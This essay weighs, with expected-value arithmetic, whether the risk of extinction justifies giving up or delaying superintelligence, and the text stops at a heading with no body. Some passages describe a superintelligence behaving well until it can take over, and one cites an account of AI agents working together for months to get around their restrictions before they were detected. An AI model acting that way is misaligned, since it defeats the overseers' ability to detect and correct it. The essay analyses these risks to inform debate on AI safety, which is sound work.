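# Can the risk of extinction justify giving up superintelligence? The expected-value arguments for and against relinquishment

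## What relinquishment means and what an expected-value comparison needs

Relinquishment is the deliberate choice not to develop a technology because of its dangers. Here the technology is superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. No such system exists yet, but several leading companies are trying to build one. People who favor relinquishment point to the chance that superintelligence ends in human extinction, while those who would build it point to cured diseases, longer lives and a much larger future. Both sides tend to argue from probabilities and stakes, so we need to know what such a comparison requires before asking who is right.

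### Joy's proposal

Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, made the best-known early case for relinquishment. Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned in this *Wired* essay about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines and materials at the scale of molecules) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. He wanted people to give up only the technologies that are too dangerous, by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of ..." and did not want to abolish any of the three fields. For example, he thought golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its makers took proper care.

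Joy's main reason was self-replication. A bomb explodes only once, but a robot, an engineered organism or a molecular machine might copy itself repeatedly, so a single laboratory accident could grow until no one could stop it. He thought the danger was greater because the newer technologies would require little beyond knowledge, which people can copy freely, whereas nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, at least for a time. Small groups could therefore cause destruction on a scale once possible only for states. Joy expected computers to be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by about 2030, and thought it would be a small step from there to robots that make evolved copies of themselves.

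He rejected the alternatives to relinquishment. Settling space would leave most people behind, and the settlers might take their problems with them. Defensive shields, such as the "immune system" of protective nanomachines that the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed, might attack the biosphere itself. He thought relinquishment had an encouraging precedent. The United States had unilaterally given up developing biological weapons, reasoning that they take enormous effort to create but that rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them. He admitted that checking compliance would be harder for technologies with large commercial markets, an objection that later critics developed much further.

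Joy quoted two estimates of the danger. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, by his own account often accused of optimism, gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which allows a risk of up to one half. Neither figure is about AI alone, and the essay gives no time horizon for either. An endnote adds that Leslie's figure rises substantially for anyone who accepts the doomsday argument, which starts from the idea that we are unlikely to be among the very earliest humans who will ever live. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that two extinction estimates may differ simply because they concern different circumstances, so these details matter. People still give figures of this size, now for AI specifically. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving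 (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

Joy granted that the technologies might cure most diseases and extend life, perhaps to near immortality, but he put figures only on the danger. He remarked that immortality is not the only possible utopia, and that nobody should pursue it without considering the added risk of extinction. That is fair, but judging whether the added risk is worth running also requires considering the benefit.

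### Now, later or never

Arguments about superintelligence often fail to distinguish three choices: building it as soon as possible, building it after a pause, and never building it, which is permanent relinquishment. A pause means a halt or slowdown intended to end on a fixed date or once a condition is met, such as good evidence of safety.

Joy named no condition under which the work might resume, so his proposal reads most naturally as "never". Many current proposals that sound similar mean "later". The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that the United States and China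 lead a halt, potentially for decades, until developers can proceed safely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) observes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, seem to favour building superintelligence after some very long delay.

A temporary pause may become permanent. In the pseudonymous LessWrong essay *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress now depends on the momentum of investment, that a pause would break the momentum, and that restarting would be difficult. Bostrom's list of ways a pause could go wrong includes a short moratorium hardening into a "de facto permaban". These forecasts about markets and institutions may be mistaken. Anyone who opposes a pause on the grounds that the world would never get superintelligence needs a reason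 to expect the pause to last forever. Likewise, citing today's risk to support permanent relinquishment requires a reason to expect that the risk will not fall.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, also takes a position between building superintelligence now and never building it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast is reckless. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and in the same passage asked the industry to slow down. He evidently uses "pausing" to mean a full halt, though a slowdown during the most dangerous period is also a pause in the wider sense.

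### The break-even risk

Expected value is the standard tool for comparing choices with uncertain outcomes. To calculate it, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome of a choice by its probability and adds up the results. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning $500 has an expected value of $50. For superintelligence, the bad outcome considered is usually an existential catastrophe. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Extinction is the clearest case, and the permanent subjection of surviving humans to machines would plausibly be another.

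Take the choice between now and never first. Let p be the probability that building superintelligence ends in catastrophe. Count catastrophe as worth zero, success as worth V₁, and forgoing superintelligence as worth V₀, with both V₁ and V₀ above zero. Building then has the expected value

p × 0 + (1 − p) × V₁ = (1 − p)V₁

and it beats forgoing when

(1 − p)V₁ > V₀, or equivalently p < 1 − V₀/V₁.

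The break-even risk, 1 − V₀/V₁, is the probability of catastrophe at which building and not building superintelligence have equal expected value. The formula uses only the ratio of the two values, so both can be counted in years of life or in some broader measure of welfare. If success is worth no more than forgoing superintelligence, the break-even risk is zero or less, and no risk is worth taking.

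| Value of success relative to forgoing (V₁/V₀) | Break-even risk | Expected value of building at 10% risk (forgoing = 1) | Expected value of building at 50% risk (forgoing = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | about 9% | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.8 | 1 |
| 35 | about 97% | 31.5 | 17.5 |

A ratio near 1.1 would suit someone who expects most of the benefits from AI short of superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's press release for the statement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, is close to this view when it suggests that AI tools could help solve humanity's most pressing problems. A ratio of 2 corresponds to a coin flip in which heads doubles your remaining lifespan and tails kills you at once. Bostrom thinks few people would accept it. If every year of life counted equally, the flip would be exactly fair, so their reluctance suggests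 that extra years count for less or that people do not choose by expected value. The ratio of 35 also comes from Bostrom, who sets life expectancy at 1,400 years after a successful launch and 40 without one.

The break-even risk climbs steeply at first and then flattens as the ratio grows. Raising the ratio from 1.1 to 2 adds about 41 percentage points, while raising it from 35 to 350 adds fewer than three. The value of success is therefore crucial to the comparison for people who expect modest gains, but it makes little difference for people who already expect vast ones.

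It also follows that two people can agree on p and disagree on what to do. Scher and colleagues write that "a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable" and point out that the nuclear industry and other fields take stringent measures against risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. They also report that Amodei, whose company builds some of the most advanced AI, has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. They want superintelligence postponed, and a 10% risk looks much worse if some decades of work could remove most of it. If the choice were instead between building it now and never building it, never building it would have the higher expected value at a 10% risk only if success were worth less than about 1.11 times as much as forgoing.

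Setting the value of catastrophe at zero is a simplification. If its value is C instead, the break-even risk becomes (V₁ − V₀)/(V₁ − C). Suppose success is worth twice as much as forgoing superintelligence. If a catastrophe leaves survivors with half the value of forgoing (C = V₀/2), the break-even risk rises from 50% to 67%. If the catastrophe is worse than nothing, with C = −V₀, the break-even risk falls to 33%. The probability and the value therefore have to describe the same event. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) adopts 15% for catastrophic outcomes, which include a permanent loss of human control, and notes that median forecasts for total extinction are often around 5%. Counting all of that 15% as extinction assumes that surviving without control is worth nothing, which some would defend but which needs an argument.

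V₀ must also account for risk, since a world without superintelligence still faces war, engineered disease and other dangers, as Bostrom stresses. Suppose that survival is worth the same with or without superintelligence, that the world without it has a probability b of catastrophe, and that a successful superintelligence would remove this danger. Then V₀ is (1 − b) times V₁, and the break-even risk is b. On these assumptions, a 10% risk from AI is worth taking if the alternative is a 20% risk from everything else, but not if that risk is 5%.

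### What waiting does to the comparison

Once building later is an option, the same probability of extinction can support building now, later or never. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk today is 20%, a pause would halve it to 10%, and success after the pause would be worth 5% less, after allowing for whatever people enjoy in the meantime. If success now is worth twice as much as forgoing superintelligence, building now scores 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, building later scores 0.9 × 0.95 × 2 = 1.71, and never building scores 1, so building later is best. If the pause reduces the value of success by 15% instead of 5%, building later drops to 1.53 and building now is best. If the reduction is 5% but success now is worth only 1.1 times as much as forgoing, the scores are 0.88 for now, 0.94 for later and 1 for never, so permanent relinquishment is best.

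The halving is the doubtful step. The economist Li Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that extra time helps only if safety research turns it into protection. Nobody has measured how productive that research is. Amodei goes further and rejects the picture of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully developers build and how well societies govern them. If so, estimating p partly means predicting how people will act, and a single figure for it makes sense only for a given plan.

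### Whose lives count

V₀ and V₁ also depend on whose lives we count. On the person-affecting view, only the interests of people who already exist count, while on the impersonal view, the good lives of possible future people count too.

The two views differ greatly on what extinction would destroy. On the person-affecting view, Bostrom estimated in 2003 that sudden extinction would cut an average of perhaps 40 years from each of some six billion lives, a total of 240 billion years. He placed this loss in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease, provided that nobody now alive would live long enough to benefit from the resources of space. On the impersonal view, the loss also includes everyone who might have lived. He estimated roughly that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could sustain about 10²³ biological humans, more than ten trillion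 for every person alive when he wrote.

The distinction also clears up an ambiguity in the slogans about everyone dying. Some claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom (2026) replies that one could equally maintain that everyone dies if nobody does, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will ordinarily die too. But humanity outlives its members because new people replace them. Bostrom's reply is very strong on the person-affecting view, which holds that these new people do not make up for the deaths, but on the impersonal view the end of humanity is a separate and far larger loss.

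Neither the person-affecting view nor the impersonal view determines the break-even risk by itself. A person-affecting comparison compares the decades people have left without superintelligence with the centuries they might live with it. The ratio is high, but only if superintelligence would extend life that far. In an impersonal comparison, the long future may count on both sides. If humanity could reach most of it without superintelligence, the ratio is close to 1 and very little risk is tolerable, but if superintelligence is the only way to reach it, the ratio is enormous.

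So an extinction estimate can justify relinquishment only together with answers to several other questions. How much better would success be than a world without superintelligence, and for whom? Would waiting reduce the risk fast enough to outweigh the lives lost and the other dangers that build up in the meantime? Could a ban last as long as it was needed, and could anyone lift it afterwards? How trustworthy are the estimates of p? A more basic doubt is whether expected value should decide a choice that could end humanity.

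## The case that extinction risk outweighs the benefits

People who want the world to give up superintelligence, or at least delay it, make three arguments: that extinction is very likely, that even a modest chance of it is intolerable when everyone is exposed, and that extinction is permanent whereas a delay is not. Advocates often don't separate these arguments, but each requires a very different value of p, the probability of extinction, and most are stronger arguments for a pause than for permanent relinquishment.

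### The argument that extinction is very likely

Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the control of advanced AI for about two decades, and Soares is its president. They claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die (quoted in Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). MIRI's *The Problem* gives the reasoning in five steps and puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments act soon.

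The argument starts with the claim that AI will surpass human ability. Within a year, Go programs went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest, and there is no obvious reason AI would stop at the level of a good scientist.

MIRI next argues that a superintelligence would pursue goals, even without human-like desires. To finish a long task in an unpredictable world, a system has to keep steering toward the result as obstacles appear, much as the chess program Stockfish changes its plan when an opponent disrupts it. Companies are trying to build this capacity because it is useful.

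Developers, however, cannot reliably choose those goals. A training algorithm adjusts billions of numbers inside a modern AI until its outputs score well, and many different goals could produce the same good scores. MIRI compares this to natural selection, which favored people who survived and reproduced but left them with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Similarly, an AI could acquire a goal that leads it to act as its developers intend during training, but not once it has new options.

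A failed attempt at superintelligence would also leave no chance to try again. Engineers normally learn by fixing failures, but the test that matters here is whether the system behaves well when it really could take over, and failing that test would kill the testers. Experiments on weaker systems are a poor guide, since a system with bad goals has reason to behave well until it can take over. Steven Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to Mars landings, where engineers can only approximate the conditions until the craft enters the atmosphere. The comparison is imperfect because engineers survive a crashed lander and can build another.

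The last step in the argument is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. More resources and fewer rivals help with almost any goal, and people use resources and might build a competing superintelligence. Even a system that did not regard people as a threat could make the planet uninhabitable with the waste and heat of its industry.

The conclusion depends on all five steps. For it to be 90% likely, each step must be about 98% likely, given the steps before it. If each is 80% likely, the conclusion is only about 33% likely. MIRI would answer that the steps are not so fragile, because many different routes lead to the same disaster. That is a fair answer for the last step, where a superintelligence needs only one method to work, but it is less convincing for the claims about goals and second attempts.

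Critics object most strongly to those two claims. Kraus points out that AI developers can stop to run tests and make changes, whereas no engineer supervised evolution in this way. He also finds no clear reason in the book to expect a sharp divide between systems weak enough to study safely and systems strong enough to kill everyone. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Problem* likewise objects that the case depends on a very fast takeoff, meaning a rapid jump from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If abilities grow gradually, developers may encounter dangerous systems that they can still defeat and learn from. On the final step, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people live in scattered places and varied circumstances, so an extinction argument has to show why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. These objections make 90% look overconfident, but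 they do not bring p close to zero, and Kraus himself thinks that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high.

If the probability of extinction, p, is 90%, the break-even formula implies that building now beats never building only if success is worth more than 10 times as much as forgoing superintelligence, or 1/(1 − p) times in general. A delay that halves the risk is worth having unless it destroys more than p/(2 − p) of the value of success, which is about 82% when p is 90%.

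| Risk if built now | Success must be worth at least this many times forgoing, for building now to match never building | Largest share of the value of success worth giving up to halve the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 5% |
| 17% | 1.2 | 9% |
| 50% | 2 | 33% |
| 83% | 6 | 71% |
| 90% | 10 | 82% |

So even a 90% risk does not automatically make "never" better than "now". Bostrom's ratio of 35, from his figures for life expectancy, would still favor building. But a 90% risk very strongly favors waiting, because halving it raises the chance of survival from 10% to 55%. People now alive may see this differently. MIRI thinks solving the problem could take "multiple generations of researchers", and with a delay that long, most people alive today would miss the entire benefit.

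Yudkowsky and Soares want to delay superintelligence, not give it up permanently. In *Resources for Chapter 13*, part of the book's online supplement, they call for a global ban on advanced AI development "for a long period of time". In another part, *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, they say it can't. They expect that researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to build AI, or that some rogue group would get round the ban. They also think a permanent ban would be a poor choice because they want humanity's descendants to explore the stars and become whatever they wish to be.

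Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to use the time to make people more intelligent through biotechnology. They argue in *Why would making humans smarter help?* that the alignment problem (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) is not fundamentally unsolvable, but that today's researchers are bad at telling a real solution from one that merely seems right. Researchers somewhat beyond Einstein's level might learn to tell the difference, and would then need years or decades to design a safe superintelligence. They admit it is very uncertain whether this would work. Their estimate therefore applies to superintelligence built with present methods, and they give no figure for one built after their plan succeeds.

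### The argument that even a modest risk is intolerable

*Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, by Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy (2023), is another argument from high probability. A Russian roulette player with one round in a six-chamber revolver has about a 17% chance of dying. Hunt and Yampolskiy think humanity's odds are much worse, and write that even a "safer AI" would mean playing "with a live round in almost every chamber". Five rounds in six chambers would be a risk of 83%.

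The comparison to Russian roulette is more often useful with the game's normal odds of one in six, since nearly everyone would refuse to play. But Russian roulette offers the winner almost nothing. At a 17% risk of extinction, building superintelligence has the higher expected value if success is worth more than 1.2 times as much as not building it. Someone who expects cures for most diseases and centuries of extra life will think success is worth far more than that.

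The fact that everyone is exposed to the risk matters less than it seems to if one only adds up gains and losses to living people. When the benefits also reach everyone, multiplying both sides by eight billion leaves the break-even risk unchanged. But exposure also matters because, on the impersonal view, extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, and because a handful of companies would be imposing the risk on billions of people who never agreed to it. The objection from consent does not depend much on p, and someone could reasonably raise it against a risk of 1%.

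Scher and colleagues argue from a modest figure, a 10% risk, which they contrast with the strict standards of nuclear safety. But other plants could produce the same electricity as a nuclear plant, so a successful nuclear plant is only slightly better than none, and even a tiny risk can outweigh the benefit. The same standard applies to superintelligence only if people can get most of its benefits some other way, or if they would lose little by waiting. They concede that their proposed halt would forgo useful abilities, though people could still use today's safe applications. At a 10% risk, the postponement they want makes sense if halving the risk sacrifices less than about 5% of the value of success. Whether some decades of delay would sacrifice more than that depends on whose lives count.

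Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has since come to support permanent relinquishment. "A pause is not enough," he told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) in September. He had already given his reasons in the essay with Hunt, which called for a pause. They argued that to control a superintelligence, people would have to explain its choices, predict them and verify the predictions, which nobody can do for a system far more intelligent than themselves. Yampolskiy likens safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine because the system would have to run forever without a serious mistake.

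Hunt and Yampolskiy point out that a superintelligence has to stay safe forever, and a risk that looks small in one decade can add up. A 1% chance of extinction per decade becomes about 63% over a thousand years. This calculation assumes that the risk never falls, but a superintelligence that was safe at first might well help to reduce it.

The impossibility argument also doesn't establish a high p. A weak chess player can't predict Stockfish's moves but can confidently predict that Stockfish will win. It may likewise be possible to know that a system's actions will turn out well without knowing what they will be. A system can also lack a guarantee of safety and still be unlikely to fail. Hunt and Yampolskiy reply that "only probabilistic confidence" is unacceptable when the stakes are so high, but they are then asking for proof of safety rather than weighing probabilities. To support a permanent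 ban by expected value, Yampolskiy needs a p that waiting cannot reduce, and even Yudkowsky and Soares, who are pessimists, think waiting could reduce it.

Yampolskiy also believes that narrow systems, which are superhuman at particular tasks such as curing a specific disease, could provide all the economic and scientific benefits. This premise may help his case more. If narrow systems could provide 90% of the value of a successful superintelligence, the break-even risk would be only 10%, and a modest p could justify never building one.

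### The argument from irreversibility

Humanity can decline to build superintelligence now and still build it later, but it could not undo an extinction caused by building it. In *Close the Gates* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre draws on this asymmetry when he warns that people may "irreversibly cross a threshold" by creating AI that is generally more capable than they are. He argues that they can choose not to, and would keep AI that people can understand and control.

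An example shows how much keeping the choice open can be worth. Suppose extinction scores 0, never building superintelligence scores 1, and building it successfully scores 2. Suppose also that the risk of extinction is equally likely to be 5% or 90%. The average risk is 47.5%, so building now scores 0.525 × 2 = 1.05, slightly better than never building. Now suppose ten years of research would reveal the true risk. People would build if it was 5%, scoring 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, and hold off if it was 90%, scoring 1, for an average of 1.45. Waiting is then best unless the delay itself lowers the score by 0.4 or more, even though building now is better than a permanent ban.

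This argument does not depend on a particular value of p. A risk of a few percent may be enough to justify a delay that does little harm and teaches people a lot. But the research has to teach people something or improve safety. In the example, ten years of research that did neither would leave the scores at 1.05 and 1, less any losses from the delay.

The hope for enhanced researchers is in some tension with the claim that humanity gets only one attempt. If the decisive evidence appears only when a superintelligence could actually take over, it is unclear how much people can learn beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Einstein worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks made its effects plain. In effect, they hope enhanced researchers could learn enough without first building such a system. Less ambitious research might still lower the risk, but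 on their view it would not settle whether a particular design was safe.

A delay is not fully reversible either. People who die during it cannot benefit when it ends, and a pause might become a permanent ban. The irreversibility argument is therefore strongest on the impersonal view, for a pause that somebody has the power to end. Waiting is valuable because it preserves the option to build superintelligence later, so the argument does not support permanent relinquishment.

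### What the public calls ask for

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence at least until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports the project, as Scher and colleagues report. Early signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence*, which calls the proposal futile and potentially dangerous.

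The conditions match two of the worries above. Scientific consensus concerns the size of p, although the signatories do not say how low it must be. Public buy-in concerns consent, and a lack of it could keep the prohibition in force even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. The prohibition is formally a pause with no end date, but it would be permanent in practice if either condition could never be met.

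Some later proposals are stricter than this and others are weaker. In September 2026, Yampolskiy demanded a permanent ban in an interview with The Great Simplification. He also said that perhaps 1,200 workers at leading AI companies had written a letter asking the government to create the means for those companies to slow down. Their request fell far short of a prohibition, and even a low p could justify a slowdown if it sacrificed little.

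### Agar's reply

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016) that the world doesn't need to delay human-level AI. He was answering Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which had urged a delay until someone solved the "control problem" of governing what a superintelligence does. Agar agreed that nobody had solved it, but he thought we could rationally expect to. He compared it to building an electric car that could go 600 kilometers on one charge. No car could do that in 2016, but everyone knew roughly where better batteries would come from. By contrast, no existing line of work leads to bringing back a live Tyrannosaurus. Agar argued that progress in AI would supply the solution to the control problem, so delaying AI would delay the solution too.

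Agar's main reason was that agency, the capacity to form plans and carry them out in the world, comes in degrees. Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name a city in New Zealand but could not plan a trip there. Agar expected the first AIs with goals of their own to be similarly clumsy. If a floor-cleaning robot started ramming people, its makers would notice and correct it. Humans would have many "do overs" and could teach machines morality as they matured, much as parents teach children. A community of AIs would also restrain any that went wrong. He accepted that people could do little against a superintelligence set on killing them, but denied that developing AI in this way would produce one.

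The point about gradual progress is still the best part of the reply, and it fits Kraus's doubts about a clean break, but recent experience only partly supports it. By Yampolskiy's account, thousands of OpenAI's agents worked together for four months in 2026 to get around their restrictions before anyone found out. Humanity survived to correct the mistake, as Agar would have predicted, but he also expected people to notice such behavior while the systems were still clumsy. On their site, If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares reject waiting to see what happens because nobody knows where the critical thresholds are. If they are right, developers could use up their last chance to correct a mistake without realizing it.

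Other parts of Agar's argument are now outdated. Agar thought that AIs would be easier to correct than teenagers because programmers could rewrite "any offending lines of code". Modern systems have no such lines for their goals, and Scher and colleagues stress that no one can give a model a particular aim by adjusting its internal numbers by hand. Developers can still train a model to behave better, which is perhaps the nearest thing to Agar's moral education. But in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a system to seem friendly in familiar situations need not make it friendly once it has new powers. The battery comparison also fails here, because a driver can quickly learn at little risk whether a battery lasts 600 kilometers, while there is no equally low-risk way to learn whether a superintelligence is safe.

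Even if Agar is right that the control problem will very probably be solved in time, delay may still be worthwhile. If the chance of success is 90% now and would be 95% after some years of work, the delay is worthwhile unless it reduces the value of success by more than about 5%. Agar needs to show that waiting would not improve the odds by much. His remark that delay postpones the solution does not show this, because postponing both superintelligence and the means of controlling it does not reduce safety as long as the means still arrive first.

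Agar compares the remaining risk to that of a morning jog, which slightly raises the chance of a heart attack that day but is worth it for the exercise. His main example of the benefit is CanceRx, a system imagined by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos that would learn from many patients' records which treatments suit which cancers. Agar says that many of the benefits will come from this problem-solving side of AI, not from attempts to build conscious robots. But a world that gave up superintelligence could presumably keep CanceRx. Such benefits make forgoing superintelligence more attractive, which lowers the risk worth taking to build it.

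## Why delay costs little and permanent relinquishment costs much if future people count

Medical benefits like those Agar describes matter greatly to people alive now, but on the impersonal view they are small compared with the long future humanity might have. Bostrom applied this view to delays in technology generally in *Astronomical Waste*. He argued that delay prevents an enormous number of lives from being lived, but is still worth accepting if it makes humanity's survival even slightly more likely.

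### The lives lost in a second

Bostrom puts the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster at about 10¹³. His low estimate assumes that ten billion people could live around an average star, for a total population of 10²³. If each person lives for about a century, each century of delay means 10²³ fewer lives. A century lasts about three billion seconds, so each second of delay means roughly 30 trillion fewer lives.

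The high estimate counts human minds running on computers instead of biological people. Bostrom uses earlier technical estimates that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. One star could then run 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster 10³⁸, which comes to about 10²⁹ lives lost for each second of delay. He mentions an even higher estimate, based on how fast the supercluster's usable energy runs down, but sets it aside because no known technology could use more than a small fraction of that energy.

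The two estimates differ by a factor of about 10¹⁵, and both are speculative. Bostrom says the exact numbers don't matter as long as they are huge. His conclusion depends on them even less than that, because delay and extinction both reduce the number of lives in the same future, so the size of that future cancels out when we compare them.

Bostrom has to assume that future lives are worth living, that their value adds up across lives, and that a life counts equally whenever it occurs. He thinks weaker versions of these assumptions would be enough. For example, someone who also values diversity, which may increase only slowly as the population grows, can accept the argument if a significant part of what they value adds up.

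Settling the supercluster one second earlier would add more than ten trillion lives, and few charities could do as much good. This seems to favor haste, but haste might also raise the chance that humanity never settles the supercluster at all.

### How much delay a percentage point of risk is worth

Suppose a successful future would last T years and produce value at a steady rate. Let p be the risk of existential catastrophe without a delay, and suppose that waiting d years lowers the risk by Δ. Waiting costs the fraction d/T of the future, so it is worthwhile when

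(1 − p + Δ)(1 − d/T) > 1 − p, or equivalently d/T < Δ/(1 − p + Δ).

The right-hand side is never smaller than Δ, so any delay shorter than Δ × T is worthwhile. Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion years and Δ is one percentage point, the acceptable delay is at least 0.01 × 1 billion, or 10 million years. Bostrom likewise says that a one-percentage-point cut in risk is worth a delay of "over 10 million years". So a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about one in a billion. This is why he tells utilitarians to minimize existential risk first and to worry about speed only afterwards.

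Later, more direct estimates of the yearly loss are even lower. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts it at "about one part in five billion". The expansion of space implies a similar figure. Light leaving Earth today can reach galaxies out to about 16.5 billion light years, and that limit shrinks by about one light year each year, which removes about 1 part in 5.5 billion of the volume inside it. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on astronomical waste cites an estimate by Paul Christiano of about one part in ten billion. He reasons that the universe is roughly ten billion years old, so its natural processes are unlikely to be destroying its value much faster than that rate. According to the entry, a decade of delay loses perhaps a billionth of all attainable value, while a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe loses a thousandth, a million times as much.

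These figures count only wasted resources. Delay also prolongs humanity's exposure to any other dangers that superintelligence would have removed. If those dangers carry a 1% chance of extinction per century, each year of delay loses about 1/10,000 of the future's expected value, and reducing the risk from AI by one percentage point would make up for about a century of delay.

| What makes waiting costly | Share of the future lost per year | Delay worth accepting to cut risk by one percentage point |
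|---|---|---|
| A future that lasts one billion years (Bostrom) | 1 in 1 billion | 10 million years |
| Galaxies moving out of reach (Ord) | 1 in 5 billion | 50 million years |
| Other extinction dangers of 1% per century | 1 in 10,000 | 100 years |
| Other extinction dangers of 20% per century | about 1 in 450 | under 5 years |
| A preference for earlier lives of 1% per year | 1 in 100 | 1 year |

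The last row tests Bostrom's remark that the conclusion can survive some discounting of future goods. The discount would have to be extremely slight, since even 1% a year reduces the exchange rate to a small fraction of its undiscounted value. Most utilitarians reject discounting lives by their date, so this is a problem mainly for people who accept the rest of the argument but discount future lives.

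Even if other dangers carry a 1% risk of extinction per century, a ten-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by a tenth of a percentage point. So delay does little harm on the impersonal view, though "ten million years" greatly exaggerates how long anyone should wait in a dangerous world. Deaths during the pause barely affect this calculation, but Bostrom notes that a person-affecting utilitarian would have to weigh them against safety.

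### Why "never" is a different matter

A pause gives up a small part of the future, but a permanent ban gives up the whole difference between a future with superintelligence and one without it. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) counts "permanent stagnation" as an existential catastrophe, in the same class of seriousness as extinction. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. This might happen, for instance, if a stable worldwide regime blocked further technological change.

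A permanent ban on superintelligence would fit this description. Bostrom lists the ability to create superintelligent minds among the powers of a mature civilization, so a civilization that never gained it would not be mature. He calls stagnation a "prima facie enormous loss" because mature technology could support astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives. But whether a ban would lose most of those lives depends on how much people could achieve without superintelligence.

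Without superintelligence, people could still achieve a great deal by ordinary standards. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people live on Earth for another billion years, there will be 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length, over a million for every person alive today. But he estimates that the accessible universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life, enough for 10³² lives of a century each. If giving up superintelligence meant staying on Earth forever, humanity would realize about one part in 10¹⁶ of that potential. Permanent relinquishment would then be the better choice only if superintelligence were virtually certain to end in catastrophe however long people prepared.

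A ban on superintelligence need not stop people leaving Earth, though. Bostrom expects a mature civilization to settle space with automated probes that copy themselves, and nobody knows whether building these requires superintelligence. People with ordinary AI might manage it in ten thousand years, or in a million, which is still a brief delay on a cosmic timescale. A ban might then prevent few biological lives. But if enforcing it meant restricting very powerful computers indefinitely, it could still prevent most of the 10⁵⁴ years of experience that Bostrom estimates computer-based minds could have. How much that matters depends on whether such minds would be conscious and whether creating more of them makes the world better.

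We can now state what would make "never" the better choice. Let s be the share of a successful future's value that people could achieve without superintelligence, and let q be the chance that they survive long enough to achieve it. Because waiting is cheap on this view, "never" has to beat building superintelligence at the lowest risk that patience and research can reach. Call that risk p\*. Permanent relinquishment then has the higher expected value only if

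q × s > 1 − p\*.

If research could eventually bring the risk of extinction from superintelligence down to 10%, giving it up would be better only if a world without it had an expected value above 90% of the value of surviving with it, after allowing for the chance that this world perishes in some other way. A world with a 95% chance of lasting and 90% of the value falls slightly short, at 85.5%. If the risk could never fall below 50%, that same world would be much better than building superintelligence.

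The formula does not include today's risk, so the case for a permanent ban depends more on Yampolskiy's claim that nobody could ever control a superintelligence than on his estimate of today's risk.

The risk of a catastrophe worse than extinction could also justify never building superintelligence. The formula assigns failure a value of zero, but a superintelligence might fill the universe with suffering. Suppose that outcome were the only way to fail, and were as bad as success is good. Then building would be justified only if success were more likely than failure, even if the world without superintelligence were worth almost nothing.

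A ban meant to be permanent might not last. Bostrom argues that the longer a plateau lasts, the more likely it is to be broken, either by progress toward maturity or by collapse and perhaps extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a ban could last forever. If the ban eventually gives way to superintelligence, it was really a long delay and may have lost very little value. If it ends in collapse, q was low and the ban lost nearly all the value of the future.

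### Thorstad's objection

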